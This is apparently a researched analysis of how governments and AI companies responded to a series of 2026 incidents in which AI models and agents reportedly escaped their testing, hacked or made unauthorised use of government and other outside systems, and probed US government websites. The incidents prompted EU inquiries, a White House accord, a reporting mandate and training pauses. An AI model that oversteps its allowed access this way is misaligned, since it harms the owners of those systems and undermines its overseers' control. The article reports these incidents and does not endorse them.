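Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the European Commission's AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The AI Office sent the requests because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

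Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December 2026 and that formal investigations could open as early as that month.

The incidents determined whom the AI Office questioned and what its first enforcement case concerned, but its powers were already scheduled. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allowed the Commission to start enforcing the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026.

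The Commission may lack power over these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the incidents happened in testing. But exempting tests makes less sense once a test has affected somebody outside the laboratory.

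So far, no AI company's incident has led to action against other companies in Europe. The known requests went to two companies that both had incidents, and reports of the requests do not mention Google or Meta, which also had incidents.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page agreement to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it morally binding, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

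Four of the accord's six signatories had disclosed incidents. Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, had no publicly known escape, and the same may have been true of xAI. So the accord covered at least one company without a known incident, but all six companies agreed to it, and it did not stop anything.

Such agreements also predate the incidents. In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House with no accident to prompt them, and four of them signed again in 2026. The details of the new accord are better evidence that it was a response to the incidents. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies promised protections against unintended access to outside systems, which is what had gone wrong that summer.

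The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies later agreed, at a meeting on 3 December, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it now owns.

### One company's disclosure, a rule for all

The clearest case in 2026 of one AI company's incident bringing action against others came on 9 October, ten days after the accord. Anthropic told the White House's new Super Intelligence Force that its models had made unauthorised use of government and other systems. The same day, the task force told every AI company to disclose such incidents immediately and repair the damage. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders wrote (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches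 spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

The statement cited Anthropic's disclosure as the reason for the demand, which applied to companies that had done nothing wrong. It did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or punish a company that ignored it. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the statement as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. A week later, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force was starting work and had again told the companies to report incidents.

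A duty to report is about the mildest restriction a government can impose. It is also well justified, because several companies took weeks or months to reveal what their models had done. Google disclosed its incidents only after a newspaper asked about them.

### What actually stopped

Companies stopped some of their own work, but no government required them to. OpenAI first halted development after the Hugging Face incident in July. On 18 August it announced that it was slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI also moved resources to safety work, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

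Anthropic followed OpenAI around the start of September. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic had its own incidents to deal with, so the order of events doesn't show that OpenAI's accident caused the pause.

OpenAI again paused training of its latest models on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. It promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) explains that the pause covered only internal development, so ChatGPT and the service that other companies use to build on OpenAI's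 models kept running.

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown, but Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because he wanted to stay ahead of China.

### Powers, trust and restarting

The strongest contrast with nuclear power is that an American company needs a federal licence to run a reactor but not to train or release a chatbot. The FTC can negotiate a settlement or ask a court to stop an unlawful practice, but it usually deals with one company at a time. In 2023, for example, it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance.

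European officials have stronger powers. The AI Act allows the European Commission to restrict a general-purpose model's sale or have it withdrawn, and in 2023 the Garante used data protection law to interrupt a service within days. Driverless cars are the closest parallel to reactors because a company needs a permit to run them, which is why California could stop Cruise at once. No order would be fully effective against the models that Meta and others have published for anyone to download, because nobody can recall every copy.

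The public trust that companies share is harder to measure. The American Automobile Association asks drivers each year whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The share saying yes rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in early 2023, an increase that no single accident could explain. In early 2024, after the Cruise crash, it was 66%. These figures provide no evidence that the crash damaged trust in driverless cars generally, though few respondents had probably had a chance to ride in one.

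Software is usually much easier to restart than a reactor. A stored model doesn't corrode or lose its licence while it is off, and ChatGPT's return to Italy required new notices and forms rather than new equipment. OpenAI must have resumed some training after its July pause, because it stopped training again in September. But a pause can still mean losing work. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI will abandon the training run involved in the September incident and start a new one.

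Cruise shows that a company can fail to resume service even when its machines are intact. It restarted tests with human drivers in 2024 but never brought back its driverless passenger service in San Francisco. That December General Motors stopped funding the service, citing the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market. As with TEPCO, a restart was harder because the regulator had lost confidence in the owner, and General Motors had less reason than a reactor owner to wait.

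### Could one disaster halt the industry?

Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, thinks a single disaster could do far more damage than any of these incidents. In February 2026 he compared the risk to the *Hindenburg*, the German airship that burned in 1937 and destroyed public confidence in airships. He blamed the risk on commercial pressure to release AI products before anyone understands their flaws. He argued that such a disaster could happen almost anywhere because so many industries use AI. His examples were a deadly software update for driverless cars and a cyberattack that grounds airlines.

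Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has described a conversation with the unnamed head of a leading AI company, who expected governments to regulate AI seriously only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. This is a weaker claim than Wooldridge's, because an industry can survive strict regulation.

The *Hindenburg* disaster, which ended the airship industry, is not an ideal precedent. Germany wanted to switch from hydrogen to helium, which does not burn, but the United States would not sell it any. Aeroplanes were also already replacing airships on long routes, and they began regular passenger flights across the Atlantic two years after the fire. AI companies have no such competitor, so customers would have a strong reason to return.

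Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, doubts that even a serious warning would change much. In a 2022 essay he pointed out that Covid-19 had killed millions of people, yet governments had not banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Soares wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, so he has no motive to play down the effect of accidents. His example has weakened a little since May 2025, when Trump ordered a halt to American government funding for some of these experiments, but that was five years after the pandemic began.

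The cases since 2023 support Soares more than Wooldridge. Deaths, a serious injury and a series of hacks led to questions, reporting requirements and new rules, some covering the whole industry, but regulators stopped only individual companies. None of these incidents killed many people at once, however, so they are poor evidence about the kind of disaster Wooldridge describes.

The reach of a halt would probably depend on the kind of system that failed. A state that suspected a fault in all driverless cars could suspend every permit in a day. To stop every chatbot, several governments would have to act together against companies whose products people use for work, and downloaded copies would still run. A government that wanted to be seen to act would find it easier to stop the training of new models, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some training without cutting off their customers.
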